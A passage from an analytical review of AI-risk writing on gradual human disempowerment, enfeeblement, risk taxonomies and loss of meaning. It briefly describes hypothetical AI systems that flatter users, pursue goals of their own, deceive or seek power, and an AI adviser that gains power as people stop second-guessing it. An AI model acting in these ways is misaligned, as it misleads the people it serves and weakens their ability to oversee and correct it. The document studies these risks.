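An example with invented numbers shows how the loss of usefulness could become a loss of power. Suppose a country raises 100 billion crowns a year, 60% of it from wage taxes. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The economy has grown and revenue has doubled, but only 10% of it comes from wage taxes.

| Source of revenue (invented figures) | Before, billions of crowns | After, billions of crowns |
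|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Sales taxes | 20 | 30 |
| Companies and capital | 20 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The budget looks excellent. The government could pay for everything it used to and have 100 billion crowns left over. If the country has 10 million people, that is enough to give each of them 10,000 crowns a year.

But the government's incentives have changed. Suppose it can spend 10 billion crowns either on a training programme that raises wages by 5% or on power stations that raise AI companies' profits by 5%. Before automation, the training programme brought in an extra 3 billion crowns a year and paid for itself in a little over three years, while the power stations took ten years. After automation, the training programme brings in only 1 billion a year and takes ten years to pay for itself, while the power stations bring in 7.5 billion and take sixteen months. A finance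 minister would now recommend the power stations, even with no ill will towards anyone.

Citizens have also lost bargaining power. A month-long general strike used to stop the factories and cost the government 5 billion crowns in wage taxes, or 5% of its annual revenue. Now it costs about 1.7 billion crowns, less than 1% of revenue, and the factories keep running. If the largest AI company pays a third of the taxes on companies and capital, its departure would cost the government 50 billion crowns a year, a quarter of the budget, so the minister has a strong reason to listen to it.

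Carvalho expects governments to face this situation just when they are weakest. Income-tax revenue falls while unemployed people need more help, so a government has to strike a deal with the AI sector to tax companies and capital instead. In return, the AI sector gains a say over what the government pays for. Countries without their own AI companies would be worse off, because foreign companies can move their profits to tax havens, and these countries' revenue might shrink instead of doubling.

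The fall in tax revenue from wages changes governments' incentives but doesn't determine what they will do. Citizens could still elect a party that taxes AI heavily and shares out the money. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has kept its schools and elections. But Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a government needs almost none of its citizens.

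### The intelligence curse and the palace household

In *The Intelligence Curse* (April 2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. States that live off natural resources often do less for ordinary people than states with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that AI will give governments and companies the same incentives, with much more at stake. The Future of Life Institute's interview with Drago, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), covers, among other topics, the replacement of workers within firms and the economic warning signs that people should monitor.

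Drago and Laine want better democratic institutions but doubt that these would be stable on their own, because people would be losing their leverage while the reforms were under way. They therefore also want to spread technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. This addresses the cause of the problem directly, but it can work only as long as a person working with AI produces more than the AI would alone.

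Carvalho presents his three-part account as an unlikely worst case. First, governments desperate for growth and worried about China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and those companies absorb much of the economy. Second, the owners of capital stop depending on everyone else. Third, people stop learning to do things that AI does better, which makes them easier to replace. Only the first part depends on a few companies controlling the best AI. If AI became cheap enough for anybody to run, people with money could still use it in place of workers.

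Carvalho illustrates the second part with a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, paying tax at every stage. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots, which would do the housework and grow food and cotton on the family's land. The government would have no transactions to tax. The family would hardly need to meet anyone outside its household, whereas even a feudal lord had to deal with a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith. In Carvalho's worst case, robots serve a tiny elite in palaces, and the rest of humanity is gone.

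A single family could not realistically make its own computer chips and medicines, and Carvalho allows that the elite might instead trade within a closed club. That version is more believable, but it requires the club's members to cooperate, which makes it more like a deliberate choice.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the same dependence as these two accounts but differ from them over who holds power in the end. In Carvalho's scenario, the winners are human, and he asks who will control the people who control the AI. Drago and Laine also worry mainly about states and companies that neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think even presidents and billionaires could end up powerless.

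Carvalho wants competition authorities to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law, which was to stop concentrated wealth from threatening democracy. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as the ancient Athenians chose members of their councils, and wants democracies other than the United States to build their own AI systems. Legislators chosen by lot would owe nothing to donors, but if three-quarters of the budget came from companies and capital, they would face the same pressure as the finance minister.

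### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is one of the most thorough criticisms of the paper, although he calls it rough notes. Davidson finds it hard to see concretely how the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies, including Trump and Xi, would lose power if alignment had succeeded. They would have truthful, superhumanly capable assistants to warn them that they were heading for disaster. There are also only dozens of these leaders, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier.

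He adds that a gradual process gives people time to respond. People may notice an AI takeover or a coup too late, but they could study gradual disempowerment as it happened and use AI to help fix it.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. A ruler might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI system do as it pleases afterwards. Once some leaders had taken such deals, others would have to do the same or fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, with no obviously correct way to do it. Another participant in the wider debate pointed out that AI companies are already proceeding despite knowing the risks.

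Advisers also can't help people who don't want to listen. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' announcement of their paper proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not create wisdom from nothing. Someone who would rather not cause trouble or question a cherished belief will get an AI that respects this. Developers could build AI that pushes people towards wiser choices, but then the developers and their AI would be steering people, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep humans in control.

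Another commenter answered that some people would take good advice and keep their influence. If only 1% of humans did so, human control over the future might shrink by a factor of a hundred, but the loss would happen only once and would not be total. This reply supports Davidson's claim that some humans would stay in power, but in this scenario the other 99% would still lose their influence.

People can also lose influence by taking advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI system that can only talk. The system gains power over outcomes as the person stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly the person stops. A company might check before release that no single answer could do much harm, but that check would soon be out of date because each answer could do more harm as the person's trust grows. People would probably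 stop second-guessing an adviser soonest if it had always been right, and they would then struggle to notice if it changed.

### Do ownership and votes survive the loss of work?

Davidson accepts that human wages will disappear but points out that someone will still own the AI systems. If those systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. Humans would then still have most of the money and, as customers, would decide what kind of culture was worth producing. Davidson agrees that only a small fraction of humans own much capital, so he expects this route to lead to great inequality among humans, with some of them still in charge.

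Economists have modelled parts of this argument. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI raises total output enough that everyone can gain. The government taxes workers whose skills complement AI to support those whom AI replaces, and the necessary tax rate starts at zero and rises as the replaced workers' wages fall. The result assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, and it requires a group of workers who still earn good wages.

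*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a more extreme future in which nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. A tax on capital could still reduce income inequality. A "token tax" on AI services would help for a while but stop mattering in the long run, because AI services would make up a vanishing share of output. This is a problem for *Position* (2026), which recommends token taxes as a defence against gradual disempowerment and urges governments to pass them before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

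Under the same model of redistribution, owners of capital would have reason to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than the economy. Suppose the economy grows by 10% a year and the basic income by 5%. After twenty years, people receive more than two and a half times as much as at the start, but their share of the economy has fallen by about 60%. Few of them would riot over this loss of share, and their children would start from a weaker position.

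These models show that a rich society could afford to look after everyone, but they leave open whether people without economic power could make it do so, which is the question Kulveit and colleagues raise.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and taxation both depend on the state, so people rely on the state more once they have no wages. Davidson objected that property already depends entirely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that the change still matters, because a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

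Kulveit also doubts that formal power guarantees real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. A reader objected that English kings lost their powers through force rather than subtle drift. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. On that reading, the monarchy's history looks more like a violent AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. The reader seems right about how the kings lost power, but the example still shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing the power that came with them.

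### A new risk or two old ones?

Davidson's most important criticism is that every convincing version of the scenario either needs misaligned AI or ends with a small group of humans in charge. He guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

Kulveit answered that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, then aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment, but mostly by definition. If it means doing what the developer wants and handling conflicts between those wants reasonably well, the problem remains. Kulveit asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it serves the institution, the officials nominally in charge may approve decisions they no longer shape. If it obeys the president personally, the republic becomes something close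 to a dictatorship.

Davidson asked why those officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. Other readers had similar doubts. One asked Kulveit and colleagues for a simple story, plausible at every step, that ended with AI systems in charge rather than shareholders or dictators. This reader wanted to know how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop companies from building gold statues to AI gods while people starved.

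Davidson tried to write such a story and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his story, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several groups of countries. AI systems that flatter their users, and sometimes pursue worthless goals of their own, sell well. People come to accept these systems and to think that nobody can judge an AI that wants to use resources to make paperclips. They take up AI rights and successionism, which justify what they are already doing, and they choose AI systems that play down what humanity is losing. The cautious minority stays out of the AI business, so its share of the world's wealth shrinks.

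In this story successionism makes people less willing to stop a process it didn't start, much as the essay on the Xhosa prophecies suggests. But the AI systems involved are somewhat misaligned, so the story doesn't overturn Davidson's main criticism. He also doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because people could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it.

Davidson's criticism supports the objection that lists of AI risks already contain this one under other names. One commenter on the original paper gave a single estimate, around 40%, for gradual disempowerment and extreme concentration of power together. Most people would have little reason to care whether the last holders of power were a few dozen humans or none, but the route matters to anyone trying to prevent the outcome. Davidson accepts that people could lose power through markets and culture without any elite trying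 to seize it. Guarding against coups would not prevent that kind of loss.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since he considers humans selfish and often incompetent. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to give control to truly aligned AI. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further, finding human disempowerment acceptable if a better and smarter system takes over. People who hold these views will not count lost power as a harm in itself, so including gradual disempowerment in a list of risks involves a judgment about what matters. They could still object to an irreversible transfer of power.

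### Could anyone measure it?

A critic can also object that Kulveit and colleagues rely heavily on human "influence" without saying how much of it people have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the danger seriously but says that the concept still needs a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military AI alone. Commanders might lose control in steps so small that nobody notices until the AI has the authority. The paper suggests that long-term studies might detect the change earlier.

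*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence). It acknowledges that any score depends on judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Two careful assessors with different politics might therefore score the same country differently. The paper also acknowledges that the number does not show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a society in which everyone has a modest say or one in which half the people decide everything.

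It is also unclear how much influence people had to begin with. Even in a democracy, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a company shut down a data centre. A low score would therefore be weak evidence about AI's effect unless somebody had also measured people's influence before AI became powerful.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) is more specific because it looks only at culture. It combines four scores:

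- Production falls as AI makes more of the culture. If AI made 80% of the music and 30% of the news, and the two counted equally, the score would be 0.45.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what audiences see that people meaningfully oversee, with more weight for channels that reach more people.
- Participation compares the time people spend with one another with the time they spend with AI.
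- Diversity compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of the human culture that came before it.

Researchers could collect most of these numbers, but some of them measure human influence poorly. The diversity score would be perfect even if AI made everything, as long as its output was varied enough. Oversight counts as meaningful only if people override the algorithm often enough, so a platform could improve its score by having staff reject good recommendations at random.

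Other research starts with individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real-life use of AI models for signs of "situational disempowerment", which it distinguishes from simply deferring to AI, since deferring can be sensible. It also suggests how small losses could add up to large-scale disempowerment. People will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win because they are more productive, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from human values while humans are still doing part of it. Conversations alone can't show that this has happened to a whole economy.

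Carvalho recommends tracing chains of ownership to detect concentrated power. Someone who buys 51% of a company can have it buy 51% of ten others, each of which buys 51% of ten more. In his example, this person controls companies worth $300 billion while being entitled to only about 30% of their profits. Regulators who looked at one industry at a time might miss this control.

Governments already publish other useful figures, such as the share of their revenue that comes from wages and the amount they spend on schools. Researchers could add estimates of what a general strike would cost and of how often governments do what most voters want. Each of these can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. If they all fell for a decade as AI took over more work, it would be much harder to believe that people had kept their power.

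## Enfeeblement and the devaluation of human effort in two risk lists

Governments and researchers are more likely to collect figures like these if the loss they would reveal is already on a list of risks. Two very different lists include part of that loss. In one, two researchers named eight hazards that they thought could contribute to an existential catastrophe, including enfeeblement. The other, a database that Slattery and colleagues compiled at MIT from other people's lists, has a category for the devaluation of human effort.

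### Eight hazards

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide for machine-learning researchers who want to know whether their work makes an AI catastrophe less likely. It describes eight "speculative hazards and failure modes". Four are things AI systems might do: deceive people, seek power, develop unexpected abilities, or pursue a flawed measure of what we want. In the other four, people might use AI to build weapons or permanently impose one group's values, or they might lose the ability to reason together or grow feeble because of AI.

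In the main text, enfeeblement happens when "know-how erodes by delegating increasingly many important functions to machines". Humanity then can no longer govern itself and depends completely on machines, much as in the film *WALL-E*, where robots do everything for people. This definition is much narrower than the one in *ARCHES*, which counts any weakening of mind or body. Someone who can't find the way home without a phone is enfeebled under the *ARCHES* definition, even if their country can still hold elections and repair its bridges.

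An appendix gives a different explanation. AI becomes faster and cheaper at more and more kinds of work, and organisations hand control to it to keep up. People become economically irrelevant and may find it hard to get back into industries that AI has taken over. They then have little reason to gain knowledge or skills.

So people forget what they know in one version and never learn it in the other. Regular practice might prevent forgetting, as when an airline makes its pilots land by hand every month, but it wouldn't help a nineteen-year-old who sees no point in training as a pilot. The appendix also puts displacement before enfeeblement, as Krook does, which makes enfeeblement partly a consequence of unemployment.

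Hendrycks and Mazeika's case is weakest on permanence. Enfeeblement is an existential risk only if people could never recover from it, and they explain why skills might decline but say little about why the decline would last. Books on those skills would still exist, and an AI system that could do everything could presumably teach most of them. The loss would be permanent only if people stopped wanting to learn, the AI stopped them from learning, or they needed the skills sooner than anyone could relearn them.

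They say that the eight hazards "contribute to" existential risk, but they do not claim that enfeeblement alone would cause an existential catastrophe, and they give no separate probability for any hazard. The appendix concludes that people would flourish less and have less control of the future in a world that is "undesirable", a word that could also describe a world short of existential catastrophe.

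### Is enfeeblement a hazard or a weakness?

Part of the guide comes from safety engineering, which breaks a risk into components:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

A driver can reduce the hazard of a crash by slowing down, the exposure by choosing safer roads, and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. The formula uses multiplication signs only to show that these components interact, so it isn't a precise calculation.

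Hendrycks and Mazeika list enfeeblement as a hazard, which they define as a source of danger. Lost skills fit at least as well under their definition of vulnerability, which is anything that makes people more susceptible to damage. If a town's residents had forgotten how to work out a dose of medicine, for example, the danger would still come from a power cut or a faulty AI system.

Some invented scores show the difference. Suppose that the hazard of a long power cut is 4, a town's exposure is 5, its vulnerability is 2 and its ability to cope is 4. The risk is 4 × 5 × 2 ÷ 4, or 10. After the town has relied on AI for twenty years, its vulnerability has doubled to 4 and its ability to cope has halved to 2. The risk is now 4 × 5 × 4 ÷ 2, or 40, although power cuts are no more common than before. An assessor who then added enfeeblement as a separate hazard would count the same lost skills twice.

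Treating enfeeblement as a weakness makes the concern easier to defend. The claim only has to be that forgetting how to do things would make other disasters harder to survive, not that it could end civilisation. But under the formula, a population that can do nothing for itself suffers no harm as long as the power never fails and the AI never makes a mistake. Many people would still find such a life diminished, and the appendix lists reduced flourishing as a harm in its own right.

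Enfeeblement also fits badly with another of the guide's tools, which measures reliability in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. The number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of success. If existential catastrophes strike at random, each added nine cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of ten and makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. This measure makes sense for an AI system that might escape its operators tomorrow, but much less for a thousand schools that each drop a course for good local reasons, because no single decision is the failure.

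Some of the guide's advice suits a gradual process. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against searching for a single root cause, and recommend looking at feedback loops and at diffuse influences such as competitive pressure. But their worked example shows how hard it is to apply this advice to lost skills. The example is anomaly detection, in which software flags unusual behaviour by an AI system. They explain that it could help to reveal weapons research, unexpected abilities and perhaps deception. They do not say that it could reveal enfeeblement, and it probably couldn't, since people may lose a skill precisely because the AI performs it perfectly every time, which leaves nothing unusual to flag.

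### From one lost skill to a helpless civilisation

Skill is easier to test than power or standing. A hospital could test how well its doctors read scans unaided, let half of them use AI for a year, and then test everyone again without it. The comparison group matters because doctors might also do worse for other reasons, such as longer shifts or more difficult patients. If only the doctors who used AI got worse, the hospital would have good evidence that they had lost some skill.

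That result would still fall far short of showing that a civilisation cannot govern itself. The doctors might recover after a month of practice. They might also have become better at something else, such as explaining a diagnosis, in the time the AI saved them. The skills that matter most for self-government are probably broader than reading scans, such as weighing evidence, running an organisation and noticing when an expert is wrong, and researchers would have to test those separately.

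Average skill may be the wrong thing to measure. Most people could not run a power station, and this does not endanger anybody as long as enough people can. A town of 10,000 might need only a handful of residents who can work out doses by hand. The town would be fairly safe if those few kept practising, even if the average resident's arithmetic declined, but it would not be safe if the last of them retired without a successor, whatever the average.

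A better test of the civilisational claim would therefore count how many people can still perform each essential task without AI, and estimate how long it would take to train more. The worrying case is when training takes longer than the community can manage without the skill. We could also use the results to judge whether the loss was close to permanent, which we cannot do from a fall in average test scores.

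### How the MIT database works

The database gathers documents that classify AI risks, whereas a short expert list picks out the gravest dangers. Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases for such documents, selected them by rules set in advance, asked the documents' writers to suggest more, and checked both the works these documents cited and the works that cited them. This produced 43 documents. They had added another 22 by March 2025, and the total is now 74.

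To sort the risks they found, they chose the existing classification that seemed to fit best, tried to place every risk in it, and changed the categories when a risk did not fit. They repeated this until the scheme worked. They coded each risk as its source presented it, without adding their own interpretation.

There are two taxonomies because some documents classify causes and others classify harms. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, which are divided into the 24 subdomains.

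The class for devalued effort covers AI systems that can create economic or cultural value. These systems may make people appreciate human skills less, destabilise economies and societies that rely on human effort, disrupt creative and knowledge-based industries, and make culture more uniform. Slattery and colleagues describe AI that creates value "through reproduction" of human creativity, whereas the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, has "including through reproduction". The website's wording also covers an AI system that proves a new theorem, which doesn't reproduce anyone's work but could still make mathematicians feel redundant.

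The subdomain on loss of agency and autonomy includes enfeeblement as one of three outcomes, alongside feeling disempowered and being unable to shape a fulfilling life. It is one of 24 subdomains, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika treat enfeeblement as one of eight routes to an existential catastrophe. The description also refers to people who *feel* disempowered, but the contented residents of the town might feel fine despite having lost all their influence.

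### Thirty records of devaluation

PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes the database, lists 30 records in the devaluation class. That is about 1.7% of the 1,725 risks in the full collection, close to the 2% that Slattery and colleagues reported when the collection was smaller.

The 30 records come from 22 documents, 14 of which have generative AI, ChatGPT or language models in their titles. This suggests that much of the class stems from a recent worry that machines can now write, draw and compose. These abilities need not affect the standing of human beings, since people can stop buying a novelist's books without thinking the novelist's life is worth less.

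Eleven of the 30 records present the devaluation as intentional, which in this scheme means an expected result of pursuing a goal. Five present it as unintentional, and the other 14 fall into neither group. In the database as a whole, 34% of risks are intentional and 35% are unintentional. Thirty records are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the complaint that the category is vague. Nearly half of the records leave open whether anyone expected the harm, which makes it hard to assign responsibility for it.

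### Two records that seem to have changed places

If the class merely repeats other harms, coders should have trouble separating it from its neighbours. Two records suggest that they do.

PromptRiskDB's record *Devaluation of Labor & Heightened Economic Inequality* is in the class for inequality and declining employment quality, although its title mentions devaluation first. According to a White House report it cites, much AI development aims to automate work rather than help people do it. Overseas workers who train chatbots, and people whose online writing or art ends up in training data, get none of AI companies' enormous profits. Most of the passage is about who profits, so the coders had good reason to treat it as inequality.

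PromptRiskDB's *Impact on labor markets (rising inequalities)* has the reverse problem. Its title mentions inequality but not devaluation, yet the record is in the devaluation class. According to the passage, wealth and power may become concentrated among those who control capital, and ordinary people, even experts, "may become less valued because machines would be performing their roles". Wages could fall, human work lose value, and inequality grow. This classification is harder to defend because the passage fits the classes for devaluation, inequality and concentrated power about equally well.

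The causal codes also differ, with the coders attributing the first harm to humans and the second to AI, although in both cases people decide to build or use machines that replace workers. An analyst who filtered the database for harms caused by AI would find only the second record.

Part of the problem is that "valued" has two meanings. An employer can value a worker less by paying less or by caring less about what happens to the worker. One can happen without the other, as when a nurse earns little but has everyone's respect. The devaluation class covers both economic and cultural devaluation, so it was likely to overlap with a class about wages. A class restricted to respect for human skill would overlap less, but the coders would probably have had fewer records to put in it.

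Two records are too few to show how common such cases are. A fair test would be to remove the titles, give several new coders the text of every record in both classes, and measure how often they agree with one another.

### Where disempowerment and successionism would go

None of the 30 records comes from Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, partly because the database collects classifications. An argument about a single danger is normally included only after someone else has put that danger on a list.

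The definitions would also split Kulveit and colleagues' argument across several categories. Officials who delegate decisions would come under loss of agency, companies that automate to keep up with rivals under competitive dynamics, AI-made culture under devaluation, and slow regulators under governance failure. Their main claim, that trouble in one institution makes trouble in the others worse, has no obvious place in a scheme that classifies each institution separately.

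Successionism is harder to classify because it is a belief about who should inherit the future, and none of the 24 subdomains describes such a belief. If a control successionist persuaded a government to let AI make its decisions, the result would count as a loss of agency. The subdomain on AI welfare and rights is related, but it concerns possible harm to AIs rather than to people. Critch's minority, who tolerate the end of humanity without doing anything malicious, do not clearly fit any subdomain.

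The causal taxonomy handles them better. An executive who automates an industry while expecting and accepting that people will eventually die out causes a harm that is human in origin and, by the scheme's definition, intentional. An executive who does the same thing without foreseeing the result causes the same harm unintentionally. If successionism matters as a risk factor, it should probably be classified as a cause of several harms rather than as a separate harm.

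### When overlap matters

One could reply that overlap does no harm in a catalogue. If a book on the history of bread is listed under both history and cooking, more readers will find it. Similarly, for people who use the MIT database to check that they haven't forgotten a risk, a repeated entry is much better than a missing one.

This is a good reply, though it works best when each item can appear in several places. The domain percentages in the database add up to about 100, so each risk seems to count only once. A researcher browsing the devaluation class would miss the record with "Devaluation of Labor" in its title unless they thought to search for the word.

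Overlap causes more problems when people count risks, as in the figures that Slattery and colleagues gave in March 2025 for 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

| Subdomain | Share of all risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 7% | 48% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 33% |
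| Inequality and declining employment quality | 3% | 41% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 2% | 35% |
| AI welfare and rights | under 1% | 3% |

Toxic content accounts for four times as many risks as devalued effort, but slightly more documents mention devalued effort. The documents that cover toxic content contain about six entries on it each, probably because they list hate speech, violence and extremism separately, while those that cover devaluation average fewer than two. The counts also depend on how the team drew its categories. If it had merged devaluation, inequality and loss of agency into one category, that category would have held 8% of the risks, the same share as toxic content.

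Slattery and colleagues use these shares to point out neglected subjects. They describe competition between AI developers as relatively underexplored because it accounts for only 1% of risks, although 21% of documents discuss it. The share of documents seems a better guide to how many people have thought about a risk, but it can count one group's opinion twice. For example, the 22 documents behind the devaluation records include versions 0.5 and 1.0 of the same organisation's safety benchmark.

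Adding probabilities is even more dangerous. Suppose a panel puts the chance of permanent enfeeblement at 5% and the chance of permanent disempowerment at 5%. If the two never happened together, the chance of at least one would be 10%. But people who can no longer govern themselves have usually lost their influence too. If the chance of both is 4%, the chance of at least one is 6%. Critch had to explain how he avoided double counting when he divided his estimate of the probability of extinction between rogue AI and industrial dehumanization.

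Splitting a danger into several related risks can also make it look too small. A company might examine only risks it considers at least 5% likely. If it split a 9% risk that people will lose their place in society into 3% risks of lost jobs, lost skills and lost influence, it would examine none of them. So even if devaluation repeats other harms, that is not always a reason to leave it out, because a broad category may meet a threshold that narrower ones miss.

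### How often people argue about it

Lists show what their compilers think is worth recording, which may not be what people argue about. *Why They Disagree* uses interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form show whose guests include many of the best-known people in AI. Two language models separately extract each guest's reasoning, and a third reconciles the results. A later version of the study sorts 1,943 conclusions into 107 topics, with up to three topics per conclusion.

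Human identity, meaning and purpose received 396 of the 3,215 topic labels (12%), second only to the pace of AI development. The topic came up in about a fifth of the conclusions. More of its labels were optimistic (179) than pessimistic (109), so guests who raised it were not necessarily worried about it. Dependence, lost autonomy and lost skills received 115 labels, nearly as many as employment, and more of these were pessimistic (53) than optimistic (39).

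Only six guests argued that AI would leave humans with no necessary role and become a successor species. Their arguments made up seven of the 115 pessimistic lines of reasoning about existential risk. Predictions that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity were twice as common. Only one guest argued that enfeeblement is an existential danger, saying that people who depend on machines gradually forget how to maintain civilisation, and that the loss becomes irreversible once nobody has a reason to learn critical skills.

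That speaker at least supplies the step that Hendrycks and Mazeika leave out. The step is not fully convincing, since people would have an excellent reason to learn again as soon as the machines failed, though they might then have too little time.

The devaluation of creative work came up just as rarely in the debate about jobs. One speaker argued that AI would push the cost of producing images and video towards zero and transform the creative industries. By contrast, more than a third of the documents in the MIT database discuss the devaluation of human effort. The choice of guests may partly explain the difference. In the first version of *Why They Disagree*, people from creative work and the media were under-represented among those who discussed AI risk, and those who did discuss it were more pessimistic than academics.

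The two versions also illustrate how much a ranking depends on whether a conclusion can count under more than one topic. Existential risk ranked first in the first version, which allowed each conclusion only one topic, and fifth in the second, which allowed up to three. The second version also had more conclusions and a different list of topics, so the new rule may not fully explain the drop.

The study is also relevant to the objection that the devaluation of humanity is too political for a list of risks. It identifies where an optimist's reasoning first diverges from a pessimist's, and classifies that disagreement as one about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. In the later version, the first disagreement was about values in about 7% of cases on jobs and 11% on existential risk, but 30% on AI and human relationships.

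For example, one guest, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, cited data that 80% of conversations with a companion made users feel better. Another guest, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, did not dispute the figure but objected that real human contact is preferable. The two could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about whether the product was a good thing.

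Arguments about the standing of human beings probably resemble the debate about relationships more than the one about jobs, and to that extent the charge is fair. But even on relationships, about 70% of the splits began with something other than values, most often a disagreement about cause and effect. Researchers could find out, for example, whether AI companions leave people lonelier after a year.

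## "Ikigai risk" and the loss of meaning

People can have an income, a vote and plenty of skills and still see no reason to get up in the morning. The Japanese word *ikigai* means such a reason, or more broadly a purpose in life. In *Introducing the concept of ikigai to the ethics of AI*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2020) argued that AI and virtual reality will disrupt how people spend their days, and will probably change which purposes are open to them. They use "ikigai risk", or i-risk, to mean the resulting risk that people will lose whatever makes their lives feel worth living, even if they are safe and well fed.

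On the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, Roman Yampolskiy placed ikigai risk (i-risk) beside two better-known classes of risk. He said that existential risk means everyone is dead, suffering risk means everyone wishes they were dead, and ikigai risk means we have lost our meaning. In Ikigai Tribe's *The Impact of AI on Ikigai With Dr. Soenke Ziesche*, Ziesche, a computer scientist who spent more than 20 years in humanitarian aid and recovery at the United Nations, suggests that "ikigai designer" could become a profession. He also discusses how ikigai might help align the values of AI with human ones.

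I-risk is less new than this scheme suggests, because the scheme equates existential risk with extinction. Ziesche and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's 2002 paper for the term "existential risk", but that paper also includes slow, permanent losses, which Bostrom calls "whimpers". A world in which nobody ever again found anything worth doing might count as one. A separate name is more useful for losses that Bostrom's definition leaves out, such as one that ruins the lives of a single generation.

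### What would people have to lose?

Ziesche and Yampolskiy's later paper, *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, gives a fuller definition of an i-risk scenario as one in which "(a high number of) humans are devoid of any ikigai". They put the condition about numbers in brackets and do not say how high the number must be. They also set no minimum duration, so ten million people lacking ikigai for a year and everyone lacking it permanently could both qualify.

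A person is "devoid of any" ikigai only if they have no source of it left. Ziesche and Yampolskiy distinguish the feeling that life is worth living from the activities that produce it, and they list five kinds of activity: things worth doing in general, play, work, learning and teaching. A translator who loses her profession to AI may still have a dog, a choir and an evening class in Italian, and therefore an ikigai.

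Elsewhere in the paper, though, Ziesche and Yampolskiy write that people who lose creative jobs to AI will also lose their ikigai. These people could still write or paint as a hobby, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect them to find it frustrating when a machine does it far better and faster. That may be true of some of them, but the paper offers no figures to support this psychological prediction.

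Yampolskiy defined ikigai more narrowly on the podcast, as something that earns you money, that you are good at and that society says it needs. Under this definition, AI that took every job would automatically eliminate ikigai. But the definition also implies that a grandmother who looks after three children without pay has no ikigai today.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy note that some people have never found their ikigai, and that others have found it but are too busy with other obligations to pursue it. AI could help the second group by giving them more free time. The net change is therefore what matters, and counting only the people who lost a job they loved would leave out these gains.

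### Existential ennui

Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose virtual worlds as a remedy. A doctor who is no longer needed could treat simulated patients, a retired teacher could teach simulated pupils, and someone who loves languages could learn one that an AI had invented for them alone. The system would observe each person, adjust the activity and give exactly as much praise as that person craved. Ziesche and Yampolskiy want policies that would make these worlds available to everyone as a public good.

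They insist that this is not addiction, because addictions do harm, and not "wireheading", which means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, because a person in one of these worlds has to carry out the activity to get the satisfaction. But their system would also use data about each person to make the activity more and more satisfying, which critics accuse social media companies of doing.

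The essay *Varieties of Doom* treats a very similar arrangement as part of the problem. It divides fears about AI into seven layers and calls the outermost "existential ennui". In this layer, machines take over people's social and emotional roles as well as their jobs, until there is no desire that another person can satisfy better than a machine can. Even if the AI is kind and generous, people are left to brood on their inferiority, possibly alone, because their friends would rather spend time with the AI.

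The essay cites the science fiction novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, in which a superintelligence creates a circle of new friends for each person. It could keep everyone company itself, but people would resent being reminded all day that it was better than them.

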